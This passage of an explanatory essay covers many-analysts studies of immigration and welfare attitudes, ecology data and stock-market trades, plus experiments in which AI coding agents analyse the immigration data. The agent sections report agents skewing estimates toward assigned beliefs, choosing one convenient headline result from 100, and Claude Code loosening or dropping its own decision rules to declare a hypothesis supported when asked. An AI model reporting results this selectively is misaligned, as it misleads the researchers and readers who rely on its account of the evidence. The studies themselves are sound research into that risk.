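The choices must have mattered, because a model's estimate follows entirely from the data and the choices, as Breznau and colleagues acknowledge. This leaves the question of why a list of the choices predicts the estimates so badly.

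One reason is that choices work in combination. In this invented example, two choices fully determine the estimate:

| | All countries | Rich countries only |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of immigrants | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Flow of immigrants | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The average estimate is zero for both stock and flow, and for either set of countries. A regression that treats each choice separately would therefore explain none of the variance, even though the two choices together determine the estimate exactly.

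Breznau and colleagues looked for combinations of decisions that improved on their main result. Of more than 5,500 possible pairs, 2,637 were usable, and they ran about a million regressions on random selections of these. None of the best pairs improved on the main result. But with only 87 cases at the team level, they could include at most seven pairs at a time, and they could not test combinations of three, because 107 decisions make nearly 200,000 of them. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports that a later simulation by Saltelli, Breznau and two colleagues found that no single choice explained much, while higher-order combinations explained much of the meaningful variation.

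A benchmark in the 2022 article supports this. Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 models, and 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance across them. A computer made every choice, so none was hidden, and much of the remaining 84% presumably comes from the way choices combine. The fair comparison for the real teams' figure of under 5% is therefore 16%, not 100%.

The gap between 5% and 16% is consistent with the explanation that Breznau and colleagues prefer, that analysts make hundreds of decisions that go unrecorded because they are too small to notice. Extreme estimates may also contribute. Variance is based on squared distances from the mean, so an estimate 0.5 from the mean counts a hundred times as much as one 0.05 away, and a few models with extreme estimates could account for most of the variance.

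The "95% unexplained" figure therefore describes what a regression on 71 teams can detect. Even so, someone who reads the methods section of one report, and even knows the author's background, can say very little about whether the estimate is higher or lower than other analysts would have found.

### Small effects, or several questions?

Mathur and colleagues argued in a published reply that the effects were consistently small, so disagreement about statistical significance overstates the spread. This is a strong point given the scale used in the 2022 article. Breznau and colleagues standardised both immigration and support, so an estimate of 0.05 means that a rise of one standard deviation in immigration goes with a rise of 0.05 standard deviations in support. Two teams that report +0.05 and −0.05 would agree that immigration makes little difference, even if both results are significant.

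The point is weaker when the estimates are expressed in other units. Borjas and Breznau, who analysed the same 1,253 models, express each estimate as the change in the share of people who support social programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. On that scale, a tenth of the estimates are below −7 points and a tenth are above +5. If the immigrant share rose from 10% to 15%, the first figure implies that support would fall by 35 points, and the second that it would rise by 26. Both are hard to believe, and a policymaker who saw only one would be badly misled.

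Mathur and colleagues' objection is a serious one for judging how large the effect is, but it doesn't help answer a yes-or-no question, because the teams' verdicts were divided however small the effects were.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. Two measures of immigration (four counting alternative sources) and six policy areas combine into many different questions, and immigration could plausibly reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions. He thought it would be overwrought to read the study as a reason to distrust social science.

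Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that hypotheses need careful specification. But they said they had wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test of this hypothesis.

As with the red cards, a vague question probably explains part of the spread but not all of it. The sixteen teams that gave separate verdicts for stock and flow evidently thought they were answering two questions. But the regression included the survey question and the immigration measure among its predictors, and it would have explained far more than 2.6% of the variance if differences in these alone had produced the spread.

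### Teams with a view on immigration

Before the teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed). Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between these attitudes and the results. Borjas, a Harvard economist who studies immigration, and Breznau later reanalysed the data and reported a significant link.

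They called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6, and anti-immigration if at least one member had answered 1 or 2. The second rule is looser because only 7.7% of researchers chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0.

| Type of team | Teams | Average estimate | Difference from moderate teams after adjustment | Average peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | +0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
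| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | – | +0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | +0.03 |

The estimates in the third column differ by 0.033 between pro- and anti-immigration teams. Miao and colleagues, who used this comparison as a benchmark for AI agents, reported a gap of 0.028 and counted 42 teams with a stated view, whereas the table has 40. Both gaps are about three percentage points of support for each extra percentage point of immigrants.

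When Borjas and Breznau then adjusted for team size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and academic discipline, the gap grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). They describe this as the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the adjusted estimates.

They traced the gap to five choices:

1. whether to combine the survey questions into one scale
2. whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
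3. whether to use a multilevel model that allows for differences between country-years
4. whether to include all the available countries
5. whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these five choices. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate of all the models that used it, then compared these averages across the combinations that each type of team had picked. The difference was 0.058, so the five choices seemed to account for 68% of the gap. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

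This calculation is partly circular. If only one team uses a combination of choices, the combination's average is that team's own average, so the choices "explain" its result automatically. With 58 combinations and nine anti-immigration teams, this must have happened to some extent, so the 68% is probably too high.

The reanalysis is more convincing about why the original regression could miss an effect of ideology. That regression controlled for the teams' modelling choices, and if researchers' views affect results through those choices, controlling for them removes that effect from the estimate. However, Breznau and colleagues had also compared attitudes with results directly, without controlling for modelling choices, and found no significant correlation there either. By Borjas and Breznau's own account, the larger gap depends mostly on the adjustment they added for discipline.

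They also did not find out how the teams arrived at their choices. The data do not record which models a team tried and discarded. They suggest, as one harmless possibility, that researchers have limited time and stop looking once they find a result that makes a good story.

### How firm the ideology result is

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), the sociologists who reanalysed the red-card data, also examined this result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the numbers depend on a coding error affecting four teams.

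The adjustment gives each discipline, or mix of disciplines, its own baseline, so the regression compares teams with others of the same background. A team that is alone in its category therefore cannot influence the estimated effect of ideology. This effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates went against the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines to include these teams, the effect was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they returned to the outcome measure and weights of the 2022 article.

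Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that there was no coding error and that the comment gave no reason for a correction. They pointed out that they had acknowledged the small sample from the start. But even if the coding was a choice rather than a mistake, a finding that depends on how four of 71 teams are classified is not firm.

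Both pairs of researchers also ran a multiverse analysis of the ideology effect, with opposite results. Borjas and Breznau fitted 883 models and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold of 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl fitted 84 models. The effect was significant in three of them, Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's comment at length. The pairs used the same data but disagreed about which specifications to include, so the share of significant specifications means little without knowing who chose them.

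Even taken at face value, the published adjusted gap of 0.085 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. The pro- and anti-immigration teams differ from each other at the 0.05 level, but neither group differs from the moderate teams at that level. The researchers' views were not randomly assigned, and some may have hidden an unpopular opinion from the organisers, who would see their answers. The evidence for an effect of ideology is therefore weak, but nine anti-immigration teams are also too few to rule out a moderate-sized effect.

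Prior belief also explained little in the red-card study, but its organisers asked what the analysts expected to find, while Borjas and Breznau used a question about which policy the analysts wanted. The gap remained when Borjas and Breznau also controlled for whether a researcher believed the hypothesis, so any effect probably comes more from preference than from expectation.

It isn't clear which result a pro-immigration researcher would prefer. A reader commented under the blog post that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare, while many academics on the left hope for the opposite. If so, grouping these researchers together could hide a real bias. Experiments with AI agents avoid some of these problems because the experimenter assigns the belief, but they have not settled the question on these data. Miao and colleagues found a gap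 between agents with opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that an anti-immigration belief changed neither the estimates nor the verdicts.

### Skill and peer review

Breznau and colleagues also examined whether differences in expertise could explain the spread in results. Neither a team's statistical expertise nor its knowledge of the topic was significantly related to its average estimate or to how much its own estimates varied.

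After submitting their own results, and before seeing anyone else's, participants also each received rough descriptions of four or five other teams' models and ranked them by how well they would test the hypothesis. In Borjas and Breznau's table above, moderate teams score highest, anti-immigration teams lower, and pro-immigration teams lowest.

Every team had just reproduced a study that found no effect. Borjas and Breznau suggest that reviewers may have preferred models that resembled it, and those models tended to produce estimates near zero. An unusual model would then get a lower score even if it were closer to the truth, so the lower scores may not show that reviewers can spot a slanted analysis.

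A larger project in biology tested whether peer ratings identify the outliers. Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Same data, different analysts*, recruited 174 teams and gave them questions about two unpublished data sets. One was whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings, and the other was how grass cover relates to the number of eucalyptus seedlings.

The blue tit analyses yielded 141 usable estimates. Their average was clearly negative, meaning that nestlings with more siblings grew less, but individual estimates ranged almost continuously from large negative effects to nearly none, and a few were significantly positive. The 85 eucalyptus estimates averaged close to zero, but about a third were significant, some positive and some negative, and a few lay very far from the rest.

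When an effect is clear, a reader of one analysis will probably get its direction right but may still get its size wrong. A randomly chosen blue tit analysis would probably have found that siblings reduce growth, but the estimated size of the reduction would have depended heavily on which analysis was chosen. A randomly chosen eucalyptus analysis would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant relationship, and the sign of that relationship would have depended on the team.

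Other analysts rated the methods, and their ratings varied a good deal. Gould and colleagues found no strong link between an analysis's ratings and how far its result was from the average. Analyses with results far from the average were also no more likely to use an unusual set of variables, or to differ in whether they allowed for groups in the data, such as nests.

If most teams made the same mistake, the best analysis would be far from the average, and good reviewers would rate it highly. The ratings may therefore contain information about quality that this comparison cannot detect.

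## The same immigration data, analysed by AI agents with a stated belief or a wanted result

The human teams brought their own views to the immigration data, and the dispute over whether those views affected the results depends on a handful of teams. An experimenter can give an AI analyst a view by adding a few sentences to its instructions, and can repeat this as often as needed. Two groups did this with the same surveys in the summer of 2026 and got conflicting results. In June, Alizadeh and colleagues reported that a stated belief hardly moved their agents' estimates, although asking for supporting results changed one agent's verdict in most runs. In July, Miao and colleagues reported that agents with opposite beliefs about immigration arrived at different estimates.

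### Ten rounds and one reported result

Miao and colleagues asked four questions and wrote two opposing personas for each.

| Question | Data | The two personas |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for welfare? | about 152,000 survey respondents, 1985–2016 | wants tougher immigration laws; wants more relaxed ones |
| Does coffee affect health? | American adults in a national health survey, 2013–2023 | against coffee; in favour of it |
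| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | about 51,000 American high school students, 2019–2023 | believes it does harm; sceptic |
| Do gut bacteria affect body weight? | 5,912 participants in the American Gut Project | believes they do; sceptic |

The study used 20 agents for each persona, 160 in all. Every agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The anti-immigration persona was a scientist who strongly favoured tougher immigration laws and thought the evidence generally showed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The pro-immigration persona thought immigration might even increase support for social programmes. Neither persona's prompt specified a result to reach, and both ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

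Each agent worked through ten rounds and had to fit ten specifications in each, varying the outcome, the measure of immigration, the statistical method, the sample, the years, the constructed variables and the controls. It could see the results of earlier rounds and had to explain what it would change before starting the next. Each round also began with an instruction for the agent to recall its perspective on the question. After the tenth round, the agent chose one of its 100 specifications as its headline finding and wrote a script that reproduced only that one.

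The experimenters kept the log, but anyone who received just the script would be in the same position as the health service in the phone-call example. They could reproduce the number but would see no sign of the other 99.

### A gap of two percentage points

The agents' findings leaned towards their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, they estimated how much support for welfare changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The pro-immigration agents' average estimate was 0.020, or two percentage points, higher than the anti-immigration agents'. If the immigrant share rose from 10% to 15%, the two groups' estimates would differ by ten percentage points.

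Miao and colleagues put the gap between human teams at 0.028, so the gap between the AI agents was 72% as large. This is only a rough comparison, because the human and AI groups were defined somewhat differently. Miao and colleagues labelled human teams anti-immigration if they strongly believed the hypothesis before seeing the data, whereas Borjas and Breznau sorted teams by the immigration policy they wanted. The AI personas held both a policy view and a belief about the evidence. The size of the human gap is also uncertain, given the dispute over how four teams were coded.

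The two groups of agents were much further apart when the gap is measured in standard errors. The average 95% interval of a single analysis was 0.014 wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.0036. The gap of 0.020 is more than five times that. Each report could look precise by itself, but a reader could not tell from its standard error how far away the other group's estimate was.

Miao and colleagues tested whether the gap could reflect real effects in the data. Immigration might reduce support for welfare in one respect and increase it in another, and each persona might have found the effect it expected. The researchers shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, so that any remaining link to welfare attitudes was due to chance. The gap shrank to 0.008, two fifths of its original size. The agents' choices were therefore enough to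 create a gap of that size in data with no real relationship to find.

The gap also appeared when Miao and colleagues replaced the agent with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. It appeared again when they fixed the estimand, requiring every agent to report the effect of the immigrant stock on a combined score for welfare support. The agents could no longer choose the outcome or the immigration measure, but they could still choose the countries, years, controls and statistical model.

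### How a belief reached the estimate

Miao and colleagues separated two ways in which a belief could affect the result. They averaged each agent's ten estimates in every round and tracked the gap between the personas. They called the growth in this gap from the first round to the tenth "exploration", because the agents had moved towards different kinds of specifications. They used "selection" for the further growth between the tenth-round average and the headline finding.

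In an invented example, the gap is 0.002 in the first round, 0.010 in the tenth and 0.020 in the headline findings. Exploration then accounts for 0.008 and selection for 0.010. Neither accounts for the initial 0.002, although the belief may also have influenced the first ten specifications.

Miao and colleagues pooled more than 6,000 specifications from both personas and a neutral one, and kept the 4,392 that passed a methodological review. The median estimate was slightly negative, at −0.0017, and 71% of the estimates were below zero.

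Specifications that measured immigration as a stock were much less likely to give a positive estimate (odds ratio 0.11), while those that measured it as a flow were much more likely to (odds ratio 5.3). For a specification that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a positive estimate, these ratios mean chances of about 4% and 69%. The treatment of countries mattered less. Pooling all countries multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 1.4, and looking only at changes within each country multiplied them by 0.75.

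The odds that a specification used the flow were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents, and the odds that it used the stock were 0.62 times as high. Each side therefore spent more of its 100 attempts than the other did on the measure that tended to give the answer it expected. Across all the options in the analysis, the more positive an option's average estimate was, the more the pro-immigration agents used it relative to the anti-immigration agents (rank correlation 0.72).

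The total number of immigrants and the past year's arrivals are both valid measures, and the human teams used both. An agent that believes immigration erodes solidarity can reasonably think the total matters more. The personas on the two sides mostly used the same analyses, in different proportions.

Miao and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model to predict from the description of a specification whether its estimate was positive or negative. Given one specification of each kind, the model ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. By contrast, the recorded decisions in the human study explained less than 5% of the variance. But the model could account for combinations of choices, had more than three times as many specifications to learn from, and only had to predict the sign. Its test may also have been easier than it seems, because the test specifications came from the same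 agents as the training ones, and an agent that refines its analysis over ten rounds probably produces many near-duplicates.

### What the reviewers passed

The agents' reports went through more checking than most papers do. An AI reviser audited the script behind each headline finding for major errors and, where necessary, repaired the calculation of standard errors and p-values. A different agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, then judged each revised analysis and had to fail any with a methodological error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate. It passed 86%, and the reported gap between the personas comes only from those analyses.

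Miao and colleagues also took ten reports from each of the four questions and had three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judge each one by the same criterion. For 78% of the 40 reports, at least two of the three reviewers passed the report.

The 78% is hard to interpret because the human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another. If three reviewers each passed 70% of the reports at random, the chance that at least two of them would pass any given report is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. The real reviewers presumably did better than that, but the majority figure alone cannot show that they did. Their weak agreement also suggests that experts applying the same criterion did not share a clear idea of what counts as a serious error.

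Better reviewers would probably not have caught the bias either. Under the review instructions, choosing a different defensible measure, sample or model was not a mistake. The rule is fair, because without it reviewers would fail every analysis they would not have run themselves. The reviewers also saw a summary of only one specification, with no list of the other 99.

### Agents that wrote a plan first

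Alizadeh and colleagues followed the original human study's procedure more closely. They tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent wrote a plan of up to 750 words before running any analysis, then carried it out. The agent had to cover all six welfare questions, submit every estimate, and choose a verdict of support, lack of support, or not testable. It was also told not to tune its results, and it did not have to name a single best specification.

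Each agent ran 20 times with these instructions alone, 20 times with a stated belief and 20 times with a request for supporting results. The table shows the runs with the instructions alone, next to 20 human teams drawn at random from the 73.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications planned, average | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| Specifications run, total | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
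| Fewest and most in one run | 1 and 54 | 14 and 107 | 2 and 58 |
| Significantly negative | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Not significant | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Significantly positive | 19% | 4% | 16% |

The number of planned specifications is the number of outcomes in the plan multiplied by the number of immigration measures. Claude Code ran about 2.6 times as many specifications as it had planned, and the additional ones were mostly extra checks. Codex ran about as many as it had planned on average, but individual runs varied widely, and three stopped after two specifications.

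The agents' estimates were close to the human teams'. For three of the six welfare questions (jobs, unemployment and income differences), Alizadeh and colleagues could not distinguish either agent's estimates from the human ones. Claude Code's estimates for housing and health varied less than the human ones, and both agents differed from the humans when they combined the six questions into one scale. Overall, Codex resembled the human teams more closely than Claude Code did. Claude Code found almost no significantly positive effects, so its results contained less evidence against the hypothesis than the human teams' did.

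The similar estimates came from different methods. No specification by either agent matched any of the 342 human specifications on all 174 recorded decisions. The agents used fewer kinds of country samples than the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included several Eastern European countries at least once, compared with two of the 20 Claude Code runs and one of the 20 Codex runs.

In a separate test, the agents tried to reproduce 72 published coefficients from the 2014 study that the human teams had started with. With the original code, both agents reproduced every number. With only the description of the methods, they got the sign and significance level right for 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex) of the coefficients, but matched the exact figures for about 1% or fewer. This was partly because the 2014 paper didn't mention some choices, such as how to treat the code 999,996, which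 meant "no answer" in the 1996 income question. Choices like this changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people. Breznau and colleagues suspected that small unrecorded decisions of this kind produced much of the unexplained variation between teams.

### The same estimates and a different verdict

The stated belief was a single sentence at the start of the instructions, which told the agent that it was a social scientist who thought immigration seriously damaged public support for social policy and who therefore wanted stricter immigration laws. For both agents, the average estimate barely changed. It was −0.008 without the belief and −0.007 with it, in standard deviations of support per standard deviation of immigration. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs without the belief and 5 of 20 with it, and Codex did so in 3 of 20 and 4 of 20. Differences this small could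 easily be due to chance.

For comparison, Alizadeh and colleagues divided the human teams into thirds by their attitude to immigration. The average estimate was −0.013 in the most anti-immigration third and −0.001 in the middle third.

The third set of instructions asked the agents to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Under these instructions, the number of Claude Code runs that concluded in support of the hypothesis rose from 2 out of 20 to 18 out of 20. Its estimates changed much less. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, and the 95% intervals around those two figures overlap.

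The agent may still have acted on the instruction while it analysed the data, even though the estimates were stable, because the figures describe every specification it ran. An agent could run 50 specifications and base its conclusion on the five most convenient ones without changing the distribution of all 50. Two 95% intervals can also overlap when the difference between the groups is statistically significant, so with 20 runs on each side the study cannot rule out a moderate shift in the estimates.

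Alizadeh and colleagues read the plans and conclusions to find out how the verdicts had changed. They distinguish between an agent writing down a rule for its verdict and then relaxing it, and an agent leaving the rule out. In the runs without a belief or a request, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule, for example that the hypothesis counts as supported if at least four of the six welfare questions show a significantly negative effect. With the request for support, eight plans did. The number of plans with a demanding rule of this kind, which counts significant results, fell from six to two.

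Relaxing the rule was rarer and happened in three runs. One agent introduced a new rule after the fact, arguing that "support" was the most defensible word because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the right direction. The 18 estimates came from the same surveys, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Another agent's planned combined test was not significant, and it used a loose counting rule instead. The third loosened its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

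Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, though. The number of plans without a rule rose only from 9 to 12, while supporting verdicts rose by 16. The counts also allow a comparison of runs with and without a rule:

| Claude Code's plan | Supporting verdicts, no request | Supporting verdicts, support requested |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit rule | 2 of 9 | at least 10 of 12 |
| Explicit rule | 0 of 11 | at least 6 of 8 |

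When agents were not asked for a particular result, every agent that wrote an explicit rule in its plan reached a cautious verdict. When they were asked for one, most agents that had written a rule declared support anyway. The share of conclusions that quoted the rule fell from half without the request to two of 20 with it. A rule in the plan gave little protection when the same agent decided whether to mention it in the conclusion.

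Codex responded differently. Its supporting verdicts rose from 3 to 5 out of 20, which could be chance. None of its original plans contained an explicit rule, and three did when the request was present. But it used a lenient rule more often, in five runs instead of one. Under this rule, the hypothesis counts as supported if either the stock or the flow has a significantly negative effect, which gives it two chances to pass at the same threshold.

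Alizadeh and colleagues report that Codex's share of significantly positive estimates, which count against the hypothesis, fell from 16% to 5%. An agent trying to comply with the request would produce fewer of these estimates. The drop may be noise, but it doesn't support their suggestion that the request had no effect on Codex's choice of specifications.

An AI's verdict can also change when it has no analysis to do. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (September 2026), Balani and Panda gave a language model finished statistical summaries and varied only the tone of the request. Each summary described a real effect, an apparent effect that a control variable explained away, a clear absence of any effect, or a study too small to show whether there was an effect. A second language model compared each of the 480 answers with the correct interpretation.

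When told to criticise harshly, the model wrongly cast doubt on the real effect in 97% of its answers about it. When asked for every possible sign of significance, it almost never invented an effect. It did make errors on the study that was too small to tell, but mostly by declaring that there was no effect. The second model's judgements are not entirely reliable, because it often marked the same answer as having both a wrong conclusion and only a changed tone, which its own definitions should rule out.

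If this result holds more widely, an AI can manufacture support less easily from a finished summary than from a full data set. Claude Code had dozens of estimates, positive and negative, on six outcomes, so it could find some that fitted the hypothesis without misreporting any. The request's wording may have mattered too. Balani and Panda report that the agents in the study by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, but searched through specifications when the request presented this as reporting uncertainty. The request that influenced Claude Code also sounded respectable, since it mentioned only "analytically defensible" alternatives.

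### Does a belief alone change the estimates?

Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief or wanted result affects how AI agents analyse the immigration data, and Alizadeh and colleagues found no sign of this. Both studies used the same surveys and 20 runs per condition, but they differed in almost every other respect.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4 as a check | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
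| Stated belief | a paragraph, with a reminder in every round | one sentence |
| Comparison | tougher laws against more relaxed laws | tougher laws against no stated belief |
| Order of work | ten rounds, each informed by the last | plan first, then analysis |
| Specifications per run | 100, as instructed | about 53 and 18, chosen by the agent |
| Estimate compared | the one the agent selected | the average of all it ran |

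The last row probably matters a lot. Suppose two agents run the same twelve specifications, six of which give an estimate of −0.02 and six +0.02. Each agent's estimates average zero. If each has to report one estimate, the anti-immigration agent can choose −0.02 and the pro-immigration agent +0.02, a gap of 0.04. An average over everything the agents ran cannot reveal this kind of bias, even if it is large.

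It could still detect exploration, because agents that prefer different measures have different averages. But an agent that writes its plan before seeing any results also has less room to explore, since it can't see which measure gives the answer it expects. In Miao and colleagues' design, the agent saw ten results, recalled its perspective, explained what it would change, and repeated these steps eight more times.

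A stated belief is unlikely to have much effect just because agents must pick one result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, each agent also reported a single estimate, but none had to produce 100 alternatives first, and stating a mild belief barely moved the p-values on the red-card data. To have much effect, the belief may also need a large set of results for agents to pick from.

Alizadeh and colleagues could also have missed a difference because their comparison was one-sided. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite personas, but an agent with an anti-immigration belief is presumably closer to an agent with no stated belief than to one with the opposite belief, so the gap Alizadeh and colleagues were looking for was probably smaller. Most estimates in their runs were insignificant and close to zero, and the instructions said that the earlier study had found no general effect. Their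 agents may have had a strong default towards a null result that one sentence could not shift.

The other study used a single sentence to state the belief, while Miao and colleagues' personas also told the agents to approach the analysis from their perspective and to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. This arguably goes beyond stating a belief, since it gives the agent permission to use the belief when weighing the evidence. Their label of belief-only prompting is still fair in the sense that no persona asked for a result.

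Newer models might resist better, as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are more recent than Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but later evidence gives little reason to count on this. *Inference after coding agents* (November 2026) gave immigration and welfare data to GPT-6-Luna, which explicitly tried to restrain its own search. In reruns on subsamples of the data, it chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis was significant. Its stated restraint did not prevent this preference for significant results, though the preference was not for one side's results.

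Researchers could settle part of the question with the agents' existing logs. Miao and colleagues kept all 100 specifications from every run, so anyone with the logs could average the estimates within each run and see how much of the 0.020 gap remains on the measure that Alizadeh and colleagues used. Conversely, a reader could go through the conclusions in Alizadeh and colleagues' study and record which estimate each one relied on.

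A full answer needs one experiment that uses the same models throughout and varies three factors separately. Agents would be given a belief in tougher immigration laws, a belief in more relaxed ones, or no belief. In each group, half would submit a plan before seeing any results, and half would work in rounds. Within each half, some agents would have to choose a single headline estimate, and the others would report every result. That makes 12 conditions, or 240 runs per model at 20 runs each. If only the headline estimates differ by belief, the bias comes from how agents select the estimate to report. If the averages over all specifications differ too, the agents also explore differently, and requiring them to report every result would not be enough to remove the bias.

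## Stock market data, analysed by 164 human teams and by 150 AI agents

In the immigration experiments, agents that were given no belief or desired result still produced a wide range of estimates. Most people who ask an AI a question do not push it towards an answer, so it is useful to know how large the spread is when nobody does. The most detailed measurements come from finance, where a large study of human teams named the spread and gave a formula for it. Two research groups ran similar experiments with AI in March 2026.

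### The nonstandard error

In *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues gave 164 teams the same 720 million trade records from 2002 to 2018. The trades were in EuroStoxx 50 futures, contracts whose value follows the share prices of large euro-area companies. Each record showed whether a member of the exchange was trading for itself or for a client. For each of six features of the market, the teams had to choose their own measure, estimate its average yearly percentage change, and report a standard error. Teams had one or two members, and about half included an associate or full professor. Everyone who finished became a co-author, as in the immigration study.

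A standard error does not include the variation between analysts who work on the same data. Menkveld and colleagues call this variation the nonstandard error, and measure it by the interquartile range of the analysts' estimates:

nonstandard error = Q₀.₇₅ − Q₀.₂₅

Here Q₀.₂₅ is the value that a quarter of the estimates fall below, and Q₀.₇₅ is the value that three quarters fall below, so the nonstandard error is the width of the range containing the middle half of the estimates. They avoided the standard deviation because a single extreme estimate can dominate it. On one hypothesis, a team reported a yearly change of −6,275,383%. The standard deviation across teams was 490,024% with that team and 245% without it.

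| Yearly change in | Median estimate (%) | Nonstandard error (points) | Median standard error (points) | Ratio on a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Realised spread (what traders earn for supplying prices) | 0.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Realised spread on client orders | 0.1 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
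| Share of client orders placed at the market price | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 21.4 | 9.7 | 1.6 |

The last column needs a conversion because a standard error is a standard deviation and a nonstandard error is an interquartile range. In a normal distribution, the interquartile range is 1.35 times the standard deviation. For market efficiency, a standard error of 2.5 points corresponds to an interquartile range of 3.4 points, and the nonstandard error was about twice that. Across the six hypotheses, the two kinds of error were similar in size, so one team's standard error reflects roughly half of the uncertainty.

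More data would not solve this. Menkveld and colleagues write the estimate of team j as

X_j = e_j + ε_j

where e_j is the answer that the team's method would give with unlimited data and ε_j is the error that comes from having only a sample. As the data set grows, ε_j shrinks towards zero, but e_j stays where it is. With enough data and enough teams, the nonstandard error becomes the interquartile range of the e_j, which depends only on how differently the teams work.

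Teams' estimates differed even on simple questions. To find the clients' share of volume, a team only had to add up the trades marked as client trades and divide by the total. Yet 38 of the 164 estimates differed significantly from the median, even after a strict correction for the number of tests.

### How a sensible method produced absurd trends

The biggest sources of disagreement were the statistical model and how often a team sampled the data. Together they could produce enormous errors. Suppose the clients' share of volume alternates daily between 40% and 50%. Each rise is 25% and each fall is 20%, so the average daily change is +2.5%. Multiplying that by 250 trading days gives growth of 625% a year, even though the share has no trend.

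About 60% of the teams averaged relative changes like these, and more than a third used daily data. Menkveld and colleagues attribute much of the extreme spread to teams that did both. A regression with a straight-line trend avoids the problem, as does averaging the change in the logarithm. Many experienced researchers may have chosen the relative change because it looks like the most literal reading of "average yearly percentage change".

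### Feedback, quality and overconfidence

The 2021 experiment had four stages. The teams first worked alone. They then received comments from two anonymous evaluators, drawn from a separate group of 34 researchers, and could revise their work. In the third stage, they read the five highest-rated papers, without the authors' names. In the fourth stage, they could submit any final estimate without code to support it, so a team could adopt a number from another team's paper.

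Over all four stages, the nonstandard error fell by 47.2%, from an average of 7.2 points to 3.8, and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles fell by 68.2%. No single stage had a clear effect on the nonstandard error by itself, so the experiment can't show whether the written comments or the five model papers reduced it more. It also can't show how much of the convergence came from teams correcting mistakes and how much from teams deferring to highly rated papers.

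Quality was more strongly linked to agreement here than in the red-card and immigration studies. The nonstandard error was a third smaller where the evaluators' rating of an analysis was one standard deviation higher, and a quarter smaller where the code reproduced the reported results better by the same margin. The teams' credentials made almost no difference, and teams with publications in leading journals disagreed with one another slightly more. Evaluators may give high marks to conventional analyses, which would make the results of highly rated papers similar whether or not they were right.

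The teams underestimated how much their estimates would differ. Menkveld and colleagues asked each team to predict the standard deviation of all the teams' estimates, with a chance of winning $300 for a prediction within 50% of the actual value. The predictions were on average 71.7% too low. This test was unfair because the estimates included one of −6,275,383%, and Menkveld and colleagues say they should also have asked about the interquartile range. But even with the top and bottom 2.5% of estimates left out, at least three quarters of the teams guessed too low on five of the six hypotheses, all but the one about clients' share of volume.

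### GPT-5.2 on the human teams' task

In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same task in March 2026 and compared 158 runs with the 164 human teams. The prompt contained the instructions, website text and emails that the teams had received. An agreement with the German stock exchange, which owns the data, barred the researchers from showing the trades to a language model. In each run, GPT-5.2 therefore wrote code from a description of the data, and the researchers' own computers executed it and returned any error messages.

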